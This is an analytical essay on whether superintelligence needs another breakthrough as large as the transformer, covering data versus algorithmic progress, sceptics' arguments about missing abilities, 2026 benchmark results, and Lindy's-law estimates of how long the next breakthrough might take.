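Comparing architectures by their prediction error on one fixed collection of text can't measure the value of better training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that better data produced most of the gain credited to algorithms. He compares Llama 2, trained mostly on random web pages, with the newer Qwen3, whose developers added vast amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He writes that Llama 2 would probably do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, but that nobody thinks this skill is worth measuring.

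*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), an experiment on Patel's website, compared the effects of better data and better model designs. It took one published model design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on the combinations. On a set of ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice, six years of better data gave a gain of 12.0 at 10¹⁹ operations, and six years of better model designs gave 3.7. All the designs were transformers, from GPT-2 to a 2025 model called OLMo-2, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of the earlier switch from LSTMs.

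The advantage of better data may shrink at larger scales, because larger models have more capacity to spare for low-quality text and strict filtering leaves less text to train on. Still, both this experiment and the one by Gundlach and colleagues found that changes to the transformer since 2017 have saved only modest amounts of compute in small models.

Mixture of experts may be an exception. Gundlach and colleagues assigned it a constant gain of 2, based on earlier literature. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two other studies, one that found a gain of 7 at 10²² operations and one that found a gain of 20 at 10²⁰. In both, the gain rose with compute. If they are right, mixture of experts resembles the original switch from LSTMs more than it resembles the minor refinements to the transformer.

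### Operations are not everything

Compute-equivalent gain leaves out how long the operations take and whether a laboratory can carry them out. Because an LSTM can't spread one text over many processors, it might take a year to train, while a transformer with the same number of operations takes a week. A later method called FlashAttention made attention much faster without changing the number of operations, so its gain on this measure is zero.

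Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their figure for the transformer may be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* makes a similar point about later changes to the model, many of which stopped large training runs from breaking down. The 60 to 95 percent of progress that Ho and colleagues attribute to scale is therefore partly due to architecture. Without the transformer, laboratories might not have found it worthwhile to use a million times more compute for language models.

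### Waiting for compute

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM depends on scale, which affects what we can infer about superintelligence from the years after 2017. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training compute for leading models grew by a factor of about 4.2 per year. On their first set of curves, this made the transformer's gain over the LSTM grow by 63 percent a year, with no change to either design. The gain did not grow at all when measured against an earlier transformer with the same slope. Measured algorithmic progress in those years could therefore be very fast or zero, depending on the baseline.

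Forethought used the first version of the figures to estimate that if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, the total gain by 2025 would have been 155 instead of 21,400. Much of the transformer's maturation was therefore spent waiting for bigger computers and the money to pay for them, a wait that a successor may not have to repeat.

Scale dependence also affects the search for new architectures, because a researcher with a small budget could publish one with a steeper scaling curve and see no improvement over a carefully tuned transformer. Such designs become easier to recognise as compute grows. Forethought imagines a world without transformers in which somebody builds a very bad one in 2026. It might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, when a good one would be 1,000 times as efficient, but people would still notice it.

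Small tests can also make a bad idea look good. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many changes that helped small models but not large ones. A laboratory with a promising architecture therefore has to test it at several sizes, and the largest tests are expensive. The final experiments by Gundlach and colleagues took three days on eight processors, so measuring a slope roughly takes little compute. But within their uncertainty range, a modest error in the slope is the difference between a gain of several hundred and one of tens of thousands. Small tests can pick out a candidate for the next architecture, but finding out how good it is still requires a large run.

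### How big is "one transformer"?

People who say that AI needs another breakthrough on the scale of the transformer rarely say how large a gain they mean. On the 2024 estimate, switching to the transformer was equivalent to using about 7 times as much compute. The newer estimate ranges from 6 times to several thousand times, depending on the size of the training run. Altman is betting on an architecture as far ahead of transformers as transformers were ahead of LSTMs, but the size of that gain is also undefined until someone specifies the training compute.

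If Ho and colleagues are right, gains as large as the transformer's are ordinary. Algorithms improved by the equivalent of five transformers in about nine years, and four-fifths of that improvement came from something other than the transformer. At that pace, the field would get the equivalent of another transformer about every two years, even without a famous paper. "One more transformer" would then be a poor description of what is missing, because it suggests a rare event when steady work could supply the same gain.

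The results of Gundlach and colleagues are more favourable to the sceptics. The many small changes they tested add up to very little, and a single change of architecture accounts for most of the total gain. They describe progress as uneven, with years of minor refinements followed by large transitions. If they are right, there is reason to think that laboratories can't make up for a missing breakthrough with many small improvements. But the second-largest gain came from Chinchilla's rule, a change to the training recipe, not the architecture.

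I give more weight to the experiments than to the statistical estimate on the narrow question of which changes mattered, because the experiments vary one thing at a time. But they measure only prediction error in very small models, and the evidence on data suggests they miss a large part of what made newer systems more useful.

### Abilities that small steps may not supply

A sceptic can reply that these estimates don't apply to the abilities AI lacks. Compute-equivalent gain compares two designs at a level of performance that both can reach. A network that can process only the last hundred words of a story can't use a name that appeared five hundred words back, however much compute goes into its training. A multiplier such as 7 or 3,200 therefore can't express the advantage of a design that can process more of the story. Gundlach and colleagues recognise that when an algorithm stops improving,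 no finite amount of compute would get a better result from it, so the gain may have no defined value. If superintelligence depends on an ability of this kind, many small improvements in efficiency won't produce it.

The logic is sound, but the transformer is a doubtful example. When Gundlach and colleagues fitted the floor of each curve separately, it was close to 1.9 for both the LSTM and the transformers. This suggests that an LSTM would eventually make equally good predictions, but only with an absurd amount of compute. The evidence is thin because the models were tiny and the passages short, and an average over all words could hide a complete failure on the few that require a long memory. But it doesn't support the idea that the transformer could do something an LSTM could never do with more compute.

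Training models to reason is a more recent case. Ho lists an estimate that early reasoning models had a gain of roughly 10 on some science and mathematics tests. He thinks the same training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, because the method becomes important only at larger scales. The new ability required both enough compute and a new idea, which was a change to the training recipe. So even if the sceptic is right that some missing ability needs a distinct invention, that invention may not be a new architecture.

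Neither the 2024 estimate nor the later experiments can show whether such an ability is missing today, because a model's prediction error can keep falling while it remains unable to do a particular task. To show that one is missing, the sceptic would have to identify a task on which transformers stop improving however much compute and data developers add.

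## Does superintelligence need another breakthrough?

Sceptics argue that today's systems lack four human abilities that more compute will not supply: learning new tasks from a few examples, learning throughout life, understanding the physical world, and coping with new kinds of situations. Each of these gaps is real to some degree. But the gaps alone don't establish the first premise, which says that closing them will take a breakthrough at least as big as the transformer.

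### Learning from a few examples

In a September 2026 keynote at ECCV, a computer vision conference, LeCun said that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, mostly without crashing, according to Leiphone's Chinese account, *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*. He said companies have billions of hours of driving data, along with a record of what expert drivers did, but training on it still hasn't produced a car that can drive itself everywhere. He added that the cars that come closest depend on a lot of hand engineering. Transformer makes the same comparison with Waymo, whose cars have driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation.

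LeCun measures intelligence by how quickly a system learns a new task and how wide a range of tasks it can learn quickly. By this measure, passing a bar exam after training on thousands of legal texts shows little intelligence.

The 20 hours do not include the 17 years a teenager has spent watching things move before the first lesson, or the evolution that shaped the teenager's brain. LLMs can also learn from a few examples in one sense. GPT-3 could pick up a task from examples placed before the question, but it did not retain what it had learned for the next text.

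How much this gap matters for superintelligence depends on the kind of work. In mathematics and programming, a computer can generate and mark millions of practice problems, so a model that learns inefficiently can still become very good. The sceptics' case is strongest for work like running a drug company for ten years, where each example is slow and expensive to produce and nobody can generate a million realistic ones.

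### Learning after training

An LLM's parameters stay fixed once training ends, so conversations don't change them. Continual learning, the ability to keep adding knowledge and skills, is hard for neural networks because the same connections store many things at once. Training a network only on new material therefore damages what it already knew. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that researchers first saw this "catastrophic forgetting" in tiny networks more than 35 years ago and still see it in modern LLMs. The brain avoids the problem by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus, in patterns that hardly overlap, while the neocortex changes slowly.

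In June 2025, Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and did not expect a solution within the next few years. Sutskever agreed that November. The news site The Decoder reported him saying that "a human being is not an AGI," because people lack enormous amounts of knowledge and rely on learning as they go. He envisions a system that would leave the laboratory as "a superintelligent 15-year-old" and learn its profession by trial and error.

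Researchers at Anthropic were more optimistic. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would arrive in 2026. Both have a commercial reason to sound confident, but they also see experiments that outsiders don't.

Developers already have a partial substitute for learning on the job: they let a model write notes and read them later. Critics reply that such a system is always like an employee on the first day of a job, however good the predecessor's notes are. Notes work well for facts, such as which customers pay late, but less well for skills such as playing the violin, which nobody can learn just by reading a page of advice.

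NYU Center for Data Science's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a method that LeCun developed with colleagues at New York University for a small version of the problem. It lets a robot's model of its surroundings adjust while the robot is planning, for instance when the lighting changes or an object weighs less than expected. This is much less than learning a profession, but it suggests that learning after training comes in degrees.

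### Models of the physical world

LeCun argues that text leaves out most of what people know about the world, and he supports this with a calculation. All the public text on the internet comes to about 30 trillion tokens, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which one person would need 400,000 years to read. A child's eyes send signals to the brain along about two million nerve fibres, each carrying around one byte per second. Leiphone gives 60,000 waking hours for the first four years of life, which must be a slip, since four years contain only about 35,000 hours. With 16,000 waking hours, or 11 a day, the calculation works:

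2,000,000 fibres × 1 byte per second × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

On these figures, a four-year-old has taken in about as much data as an LLM gets from the entire internet.

But a byte of vision carries less new information than a byte of text, because each moment of what we see mostly repeats the last. Children who are blind from birth receive almost no visual data, yet they learn to reason as well as anyone else. So the number of bytes can't be what matters most, though experience of acting in the world may matter a great deal.

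LeCun's alternative is JEPA, the joint embedding predictive architecture, which he introduced in 2022. It differs from an LLM in what it predicts. An LLM reads the start of a text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, which is possible because the vocabulary is limited. It then learns from how much probability it gave to the token that came next.

Applying this approach directly to video would mean predicting every pixel of the next frame. LeCun thinks that is the wrong problem. If a camera is filming the corner of a room, the next frame depends on whether somebody walks in, and nothing in the current frame reveals that. A network that has to predict every pixel also uses computation on unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree moves.

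JEPA training avoids this in five steps:

1. The program takes a video clip and hides part of it.
2. An encoder, which is a network that summarises its input, turns the visible part into a list of numbers.
3. Another encoder turns the hidden part into a list of the same kind.
4. A predictor network tries to work out the hidden part's list from the visible part's list.
5. The program measures how far apart the predicted list and the real one are, and adjusts the networks to reduce the difference.

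If x is the visible part, y the hidden part, E and E′ the two encoders and P the predictor, the errors that the two kinds of system learn from are:

LLM: error = −log p(next token | earlier tokens)

JEPA: error = distance between P(E(x)) and E′(y)

JEPA doesn't reconstruct the hidden pixels, so its encoders can drop the leaves, which are unpredictable, and keep the car that is about to turn. But if the encoders turned every clip into the same list of numbers, the prediction would always be perfect and the system would have learned nothing. Designers can prevent this in several ways, such as making the encoder for the hidden part a slow-moving average of the other encoder.

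For planning, the predictor also receives a proposed action and predicts the resulting state of the world. The system can then compare many sequences of actions and carry out the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. According to Transformer, a robot using V-JEPA 2, Meta's version, learned to move objects it had not seen before.

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop these ideas. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reported that the company raised $1.03 billion and that its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that the project "starts with fundamental research". LeCun accepts that LLMs are getting very good at writing code, but "it's not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all," he told Wired in March 2026, in remarks reprinted in The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision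 challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he repeated the point in Paris that July. At ECCV he advised researchers to stop working on LLMs.

JEPA's results so far are mostly in video and short robot tasks, which are far from the cognitive work that defines superintelligence. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that new papers from LeCun's circle supported JEPA's choice of what to predict but showed that current models were brittle. The argument may not require replacing LLMs, either. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l'ambition d'une IA qui comprend le monde*, a French account of AMI Labs' launch, describes world models as a complement to language models.

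### Generalising beyond the training data

A system generalises when it does well on cases that differ from its training examples. Sutskever thinks the main weakness of current AI is that it generalises poorly. "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," he told Patel in an interview on 25 November 2025, *Ilya Sutskever*. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, says he was puzzled that LLMs do so well on tests but often disappoint in practice, and that he suspected reinforcement learning or a poor choice of training data was to blame.

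Sutskever expected another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform what AI can do, so he spoke of a new "age of research". He founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024 to do this research. In July 2026, the company got access to about ten times more computing power through a deal with Nvidia. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," he said, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

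He evidently believes that SSI has found at least part of what was missing. The only hint of what it might be is his remark, reported in The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов…* (2026), that the company studies overlooked aspects of how the human brain works. Nvidia's staff have seen the research, which is not public. SSI had released no model, product or paper by autumn 2026, and FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) put the chance of it showing anything before the end of the year at 8 percent.

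François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, designed the ARC-AGI tests, which measure how well systems handle unfamiliar problems. He said in 2024 that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", because the success of LLMs had drawn attention away from other ideas. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated the remark in October 2026. The remark describes a delay that Chollet thought had already happened, so it isn't a forecast of how long AGI will take.

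Marcus, who has argued against scaling since 2022, adds that scaling hasn't produced AGI so far. That's true, but neither has any other method, so we can't infer from this which approach will. In September 2026 he also disputed that OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra was AGI, as the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026).

### The sceptics' own dates

In the November 2025 interview, Sutskever said an AI that learns as well as a human and then becomes superhuman was 5 to 20 years away, which means between 2030 and 2045, according to The Rundown AI's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on AI's future*. Hassabis's date for AGI, around 2030, is at the early end of that range.

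Karpathy's "decade away" of October 2025 implies about 2035, but much of what he said at the time about AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, soon went out of date. He said "they just don't work". In November he still wrote about 80 percent of his code by hand, but by December agents wrote 80 percent of it, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic to build a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pre-training, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Hires OpenAI Co-Founder Andrej Karpathy in Major Talent Win* (2026).

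In October Karpathy wrote that a small group of professionals was feeling "the vertigo of the curve going vertical", according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*. In February 2026 he also said that agents still needed human direction, judgement and taste, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*. He doesn't seem to have replaced his ten-year forecast from October 2025 with a new one, but citing it as his current view would be misleading without mentioning how much of his assessment has changed.

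Altman's position is less clear. In March 2026 he bet on a successor to the transformer and suggested using AI to help find it. Fourteen months earlier he had written that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, so Marcus calls the bet a retreat, but the two statements are compatible. Altman could believe that OpenAI knows how to build AGI and still expect someone to invent a much better architecture.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said a month later that the debate about how far text models can go was over. "It is going to go to AGI," he told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman asked AI laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each increase. They would have little reason to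 propose such limits now if they thought superintelligence was decades away. But the proposal may also suit OpenAI's interests, and it doesn't settle whether superintelligence needs another breakthrough.

### Limits that have fallen

The best evidence against premise 1 is that existing methods have kept improving, often on tasks that people expected to stop them. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that computers struggled to tell a cat from a car until 2012 and to beat the best Go players until 2016, and that in 2019 they could barely hold a coherent conversation. The latest weakness it lists, from July 2025, is that AIs playing the video game Pokémon struggled with long-term memory and consistent planning.

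Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews predictions he published in March 2025. He had named four drivers of progress: pre-training, reinforcement learning, giving models more time to compute an answer, and software that lets them act as agents. All four were still driving progress in October 2026, and his figures for the end of 2026 turned out to be too low. Todd is assessing his own predictions, but because he underestimated progress, he is less likely to have been biased in the technology's favor.

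There is reason to expect at least one of the four, reinforcement learning, to slow down. When it takes 1 percent of training compute, a tenfold increase adds only 9 percent to the total. When it takes half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Sutskever said in 2025 that laboratories might already have passed that point, though he was relying on what people were saying on Twitter. Models still improved in 2026, but each further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning will cost far more than the early ones did.

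Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 test rose quickly in 2026. The test, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March, places a player in small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. Humans can solve all of the games. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that the best frontier model scored 0.5 percent. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

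*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on 3 September with the standard harness, the software that connects the model to the games. On the same day, the model scored 99.9 percent with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The 62.7 percent score is the one to compare with other companies' models. The extra 37 points came from software outside the network.

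The other test is Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. The best score was about 5 percent when the tier came out in July 2025. Epoch later found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and replaced Tier 4's original 50 problems with a corrected set. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored about 98 percent, missing one problem, and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). If the original Tier 4 had a similar share of errors, they may have held down the early score, but they can't explain most of the rise.

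AI systems have since gone beyond problems with known answers. In October 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI #189* reported that OpenAI had published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. A month later, his *AI #196* reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem. Both reports come from one commentator, and mathematicians will need time to check so much material. If most of it holds up, it will be very hard to defend the simplest version of the generalisation argument, that LLMs can only repeat what is in their training data.

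### What the tests leave out

ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing what Chollet and LeCun say matters, because the player has to learn something new from little experience. But each game is short and takes place on a screen. A high score doesn't show that a system can learn a job over six months or load a dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen. The foundation said it was not claiming GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

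FrontierMath problems have definite answers that a computer can check. A computer can also check many proofs of open problems, step by step, if mathematicians write them in Lean, a formal proof language. Reinforcement learning works best where results are easy to check, so success in mathematics may be weak evidence of how well a system will do at work where nobody knows for years whether a decision was right. These tests also don't measure whether a system can choose which problem is worth solving.

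The gap between scores and usefulness that puzzled Sutskever has not disappeared. In December 2026, Zvi judged in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but "took steps back on many forms of usefulness", though this is one user's impression.

Outsiders also can't be sure that these results came from the old architecture. OpenAI doesn't publish the design of its leading models, so GPT-6 Astra could include a change that outsiders would consider a breakthrough if they knew about it. In that case, premise 1 might be true and part of the search might already be over.

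### A new recipe may be enough

A missing ability may require a new training method rather than a new architecture. Training on human ratings in 2022 and reinforcement learning for reasoning in 2024 each gave models an ability that earlier ones largely lacked.

Reasoning is an especially useful case because LeCun's criticism of the architecture was correct about a single step but didn't hold for the whole system over many steps. He points out that an LLM doesn't deliberate while it produces a single token, because the text passes through the layers only once. LLMs make up for this by writing out many intermediate tokens, and with the right training, that was enough to solve nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4.

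The distinction also applies to the sceptics' proposals. The encoders in V-JEPA 2 are transformers adapted to video. Despite the word "architecture" in its name, JEPA mainly changes what the network learns to predict, which is part of the recipe. The causes Sutskever suspects, reinforcement learning and the choice of data, are also part of the recipe.

Continual learning is the most likely of the four to need a new architecture, because networks forget as a result of storing everything in the same connections. Adding a separate fast memory, like the hippocampus, would be a substantial change to the design. But developers might also manage without a new architecture by training a model to prepare its own study material and then updating a copy of it at regular intervals. Nobody has publicly shown which of these approaches would be enough.

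A sceptic can fairly object that lists of limits AI has overcome leave out the ones it hasn't. LeCun's examples have lasted much longer. A ten-year-old can clear the table and fill the dishwasher almost without instruction, but even after years of scaling, no robot can reliably do the same in unfamiliar kitchens. These examples show that some limits persist, but not whether overcoming them will take a new idea, better data or just cheaper robots.

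A recipe change can also be as big a breakthrough as the transformer, so a weaker version of premise 1, that AI needs another big idea of some kind, might still be true. This version is more plausible than the claim about architecture, but it gives less support to a long wait, because the recipe changes of 2022 and 2024 came only two years apart.

### Zero, one or two

In a 2023 TED talk, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book that the If Anyone Builds It website accompanies, guessed that superintelligence would come after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". Even the difference between zero and one leads to very different forecasts of when it will arrive.

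If superintelligence needs no further breakthrough, its date depends on how fast laboratories can add compute and data and make small improvements, so forecasters can extend existing trends. Each generation of models would take over slightly harder work than the last, so there would be warning signs. Governments could also monitor the huge data centres that development requires.

If superintelligence needs one more breakthrough, those trends are much less useful for predicting the date. Systems could keep getting better at mathematics and programming for years without ever doing open-ended research on their own, until somebody finds the missing piece. Change could then be fast, because the first system with the missing ability would also have the advantages LLMs already have over people, including vast knowledge and very high speed. Some people call these unused advantages an overhang. A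 breakthrough in 2035 could therefore lead to superintelligence in less time than one in 2027 would, because the rest of the system would be stronger.

The length of the search also depends on how many breakthroughs are needed. Suppose, for illustration, that breakthroughs arrive at random, one every five years on average.

| Breakthroughs still needed | Average search | Chance the search ends within 5 years | Chance it ends within 10 years |
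|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 5 years | 63% | 86% |
| 2 | 10 years | 26% | 59% |

Someone who thinks zero, one and two missing breakthroughs are equally likely would give the search a 63 percent chance of ending within five years, the average of the three rows. These figures leave out the time a breakthrough takes to mature, and the five-year average wait for each breakthrough is invented. But they show that someone who is fairly sure something is missing, and unsure how much, should consider a wide range of dates.

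One participant in an online debate about Yudkowsky's phrase doubted that there would be a sudden jump, arguing that new methods usually start out bad and improve in stages. Reasoning models were the largest public breakthrough of their time, yet OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023, almost a year before it released o1. The participant gave about a 10 percent chance that a single month's breakthrough would produce very powerful AI from a much lower starting point. They gave about 40 percent to a gentler version, in which very powerful AI arrives during a burst of faster progress, less than a year after a change of method.

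Another participant said that spending on AI can't keep growing at its recent rate for long, so training compute would probably grow only about a third as fast after 2028 to 2030. They added that if AI still can't carry out its own research a few years after that, it will look much less likely that superintelligence needs no further breakthroughs, and forecasts will have to depend more on how often new ideas turn up.

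## How long might the next breakthrough take to find?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander estimates that the next breakthrough as big as the transformer will take about nine years to find, with a one-in-four chance that it takes three years or less. For the sake of argument, he accepts the sceptics' claim that AI needs a new paradigm.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander starts by asking how much of today's technology a new paradigm would keep. He compares AI systems to species on an evolutionary tree. All chatbots share a recent ancestor, but their last common ancestor with many other neural networks is the multi-layer perceptron, a simple layered network from 1967. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is one, and will probably use deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. LeCun would keep deep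 learning but give up LLMs, so he needs an invention about as big as the transformer. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, which might take an invention as big as deep learning.

### Where the nine years come from

Alexander bases his numbers on Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that we should expect something to last about as long again as it already has. He applies it to the period since 2017, in which nobody has produced another advance as big as the transformer. That period has lasted nine years, so he expects it to last nine more.

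The full rule gives a probability for every possible wait. If a years have passed without a successor, the chance that the wait lasts more than t further years is

P(wait > t) = a / (a + t)

With a = 9, the chance of waiting longer than t years is one half when t = 9, so the median wait is nine years. The chance is three quarters when t = 3 (9/12), which leaves a one-in-four chance of a wait shorter than three years, and it falls to one quarter when t = 27. For an advance as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, a is 16 and all the waits are longer. The table also shows the waits when a is measured from the two later milestones on his list.

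| Clock starts with | Years so far | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Training on human ratings (2022) | 4 | 1.3 years | 4 years | 12 years |
| Reasoning before answering (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |

Someone who thinks AI needs only a new training recipe could reasonably use the last two rows and would expect to wait two to four years.

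Alexander emphasises the short end of the range, but the same formula gives a one-in-four chance that the next transformer-sized advance comes after 2053, and an 8 percent chance that it takes more than a century. A sceptic could quote those figures with as much justification as Alexander quotes three years. He is right that the rule gives no grounds for dismissing the next few years, but the same is true of a very long wait.

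The range also depends on whether "about as long again" in the rule of thumb refers to the median wait or the average wait. Both are fair readings. In Alexander's version, the median wait equals the age, and the average is infinite because very long waits are so likely. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long signals from alien technology might last, makes the average remaining life proportional to the age. If the average equals the age, a, the chance of waiting more than t years is the square of a/(a + t). For the transformer, that gives a median wait of 3.7 years and a one-in-four chance of more than nine.

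### Does the rule work?

A reader of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, objected that Alexander was doing statistics with a single data point. We can at least check what the rule would have predicted in the past.

In 2016 the latest big advance on Alexander's list was deep learning, then six years old. The rule gave a median wait of six more years for the next advance, and a 14 percent chance that it would arrive within a year. The transformer arrived in 2017. For a successor to the LSTM, then 19 years old, the rule would have given a median date of 2035 and a 5 percent chance of arrival within a year.

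Events with a 5 percent chance sometimes happen, so one bad forecast doesn't refute the rule. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* suggests imagining a forecast updated every year. For the LSTM, whose successor came after 20 years, the median forecast of the remaining wait would have been too short until 2007 and too long afterwards. The true remaining wait would have fallen between the 25th and 75th percentiles from 2002 to 2012. That is half of the 20 years, which matches the 50 percent probability the forecast gives that range.

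Unfortunately, the rule would pass this test for anything. If the LSTM had lasted 40 years, the forecasts would have been right in the same sense from year 10 to year 30, again half the time. The physicist Carlton Caves made this criticism of the version that J. Richard Gott published in 1993. Gott reasoned that if you look at something at no special moment, you are equally likely to be at any point in its lifetime. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, showed that this is true only while you don't know how old the thing is. Once you know its age, your forecast has to depend on how long you thought such things last before you looked. If S(T) is the chance you gave to a total duration longer than T, then

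P(wait > t) = S(a + t) / S(a)

This matches Gott's rule only if S(T) halves whenever T doubles, which means no duration is typical. Caves therefore recommends the rule only for things with "no identifiable time scales".

The Chicago White Sox are an example of how Gott's rule can go wrong. In 1996, the baseball team had not won the World Series since 1917, so the rule gave it a 10 percent chance of winning again by 2005. Caves points out that giving each of 30 clubs an equal chance every year would have made it 26 percent. The team won in 2005. Caves's earlier paper of the same name, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, has a more absurd example. In 1993, when Gott was 46, his rule gave him a one-in-three chance of living past 139.

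Readers of Astral Codex Ten had a similar argument using everyday examples. Suppose you are playing a video game and waiting for a random item whose rarity you don't know. The longer you play without finding it, the rarer it probably is, so your estimate of the remaining wait should grow. But if buses usually come every 20 minutes and you have waited 17, the next one is probably close. One reader who had found Lindy's law strange accepted it for the game, but replied that we know more about AI than about the item, because we can see when earlier advances arrived.

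The discovery of new architectures doesn't follow a schedule, but past discoveries give some evidence of how rare they are.

### Are breakthroughs speeding up?

The gaps between the dated milestones on Alexander's list are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. If that trend continued, the next milestone would be due about now.

Much of the trend comes from the choice of milestones. The list omits backpropagation (1986) and the LSTM (1997), and adding them splits the 43-year gap into gaps of 19, 11 and 13 years. The later gaps are still shorter, but the milestones of 2022 and 2024 were changes to how models are trained, and nobody knows whether they will look important in 2050. Lists like this tend to include minor advances only if they are recent.

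If only leading architectures for language count, there is just one gap to go by, the 20 years from the LSTM to the transformer. Another gap of that length would put the successor in 2037. So the record supports a gap of two to 20 years, depending on how big an advance has to be to count.

Alexander's estimate also leaves out whether the next big advance will supply the particular ability the sceptics are waiting for. He uses Lindy's law to predict when the next advance of a certain size will come, but that advance could make models ten times cheaper to train and still not let them learn on the job. If only half of such advances supplied that ability, the wait would be longer than the table suggests.

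### Counting effort instead of years

Alexander thinks the real wait will be shorter than Lindy's law predicts. He accepts that researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, but says growing fields usually offset this by adding people, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. AI has added researchers unusually fast, and AI systems may soon contribute too, so he calls the law "a useful upper bound".

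Davidson (2021) made this adjustment formally in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* to forecast AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He treated each year of AI research since 1956 as a trial that could have produced AGI. Nobody knows a trial's chance of success, but every failure is a reason to lower the estimate.

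The simplest method is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real record. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66, and the chance by 2036 is 20 percent. But Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given a 50 percent chance of AGI within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten years.

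Davidson replaced that 50 percent with 1 in 300, after looking at how long other ambitious technologies had taken. The chance of AGI by 2036 fell to 4 percent. His calculation fits the same pattern as Lindy's law, with one extra number:

P(wait > t) = (h + a) / (h + a + t)

Here h is, in effect, the number of imaginary failed years added before the real ones. It is 299 in Davidson's main case, 1 for Laplace and 0 for Lindy. Alexander's estimate uses 0, which assumes that nobody in 2017 knew anything about how hard the next breakthrough would be. Someone who gave it a 10 percent chance of arriving in the first year would set h to 9. The median wait from 2026 would then be 18 years instead of nine, and the 25th percentile six years instead of three.

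Davidson then changed what counts as a trial. In one version, a trial is a 1 percent increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have ever done. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, each year contains the same number of trials, so growth raises the forecast only when it is faster than normal. Davidson took 4.3 percent a year as normal, based on the history of American research, and 11 percent for AI, based on the number of papers published up to 2019. With these rates, the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 doubled to 8 percent. When a trial was instead a 1 percent increase in the compute used for the largest training run, the estimate rose to 15 percent.

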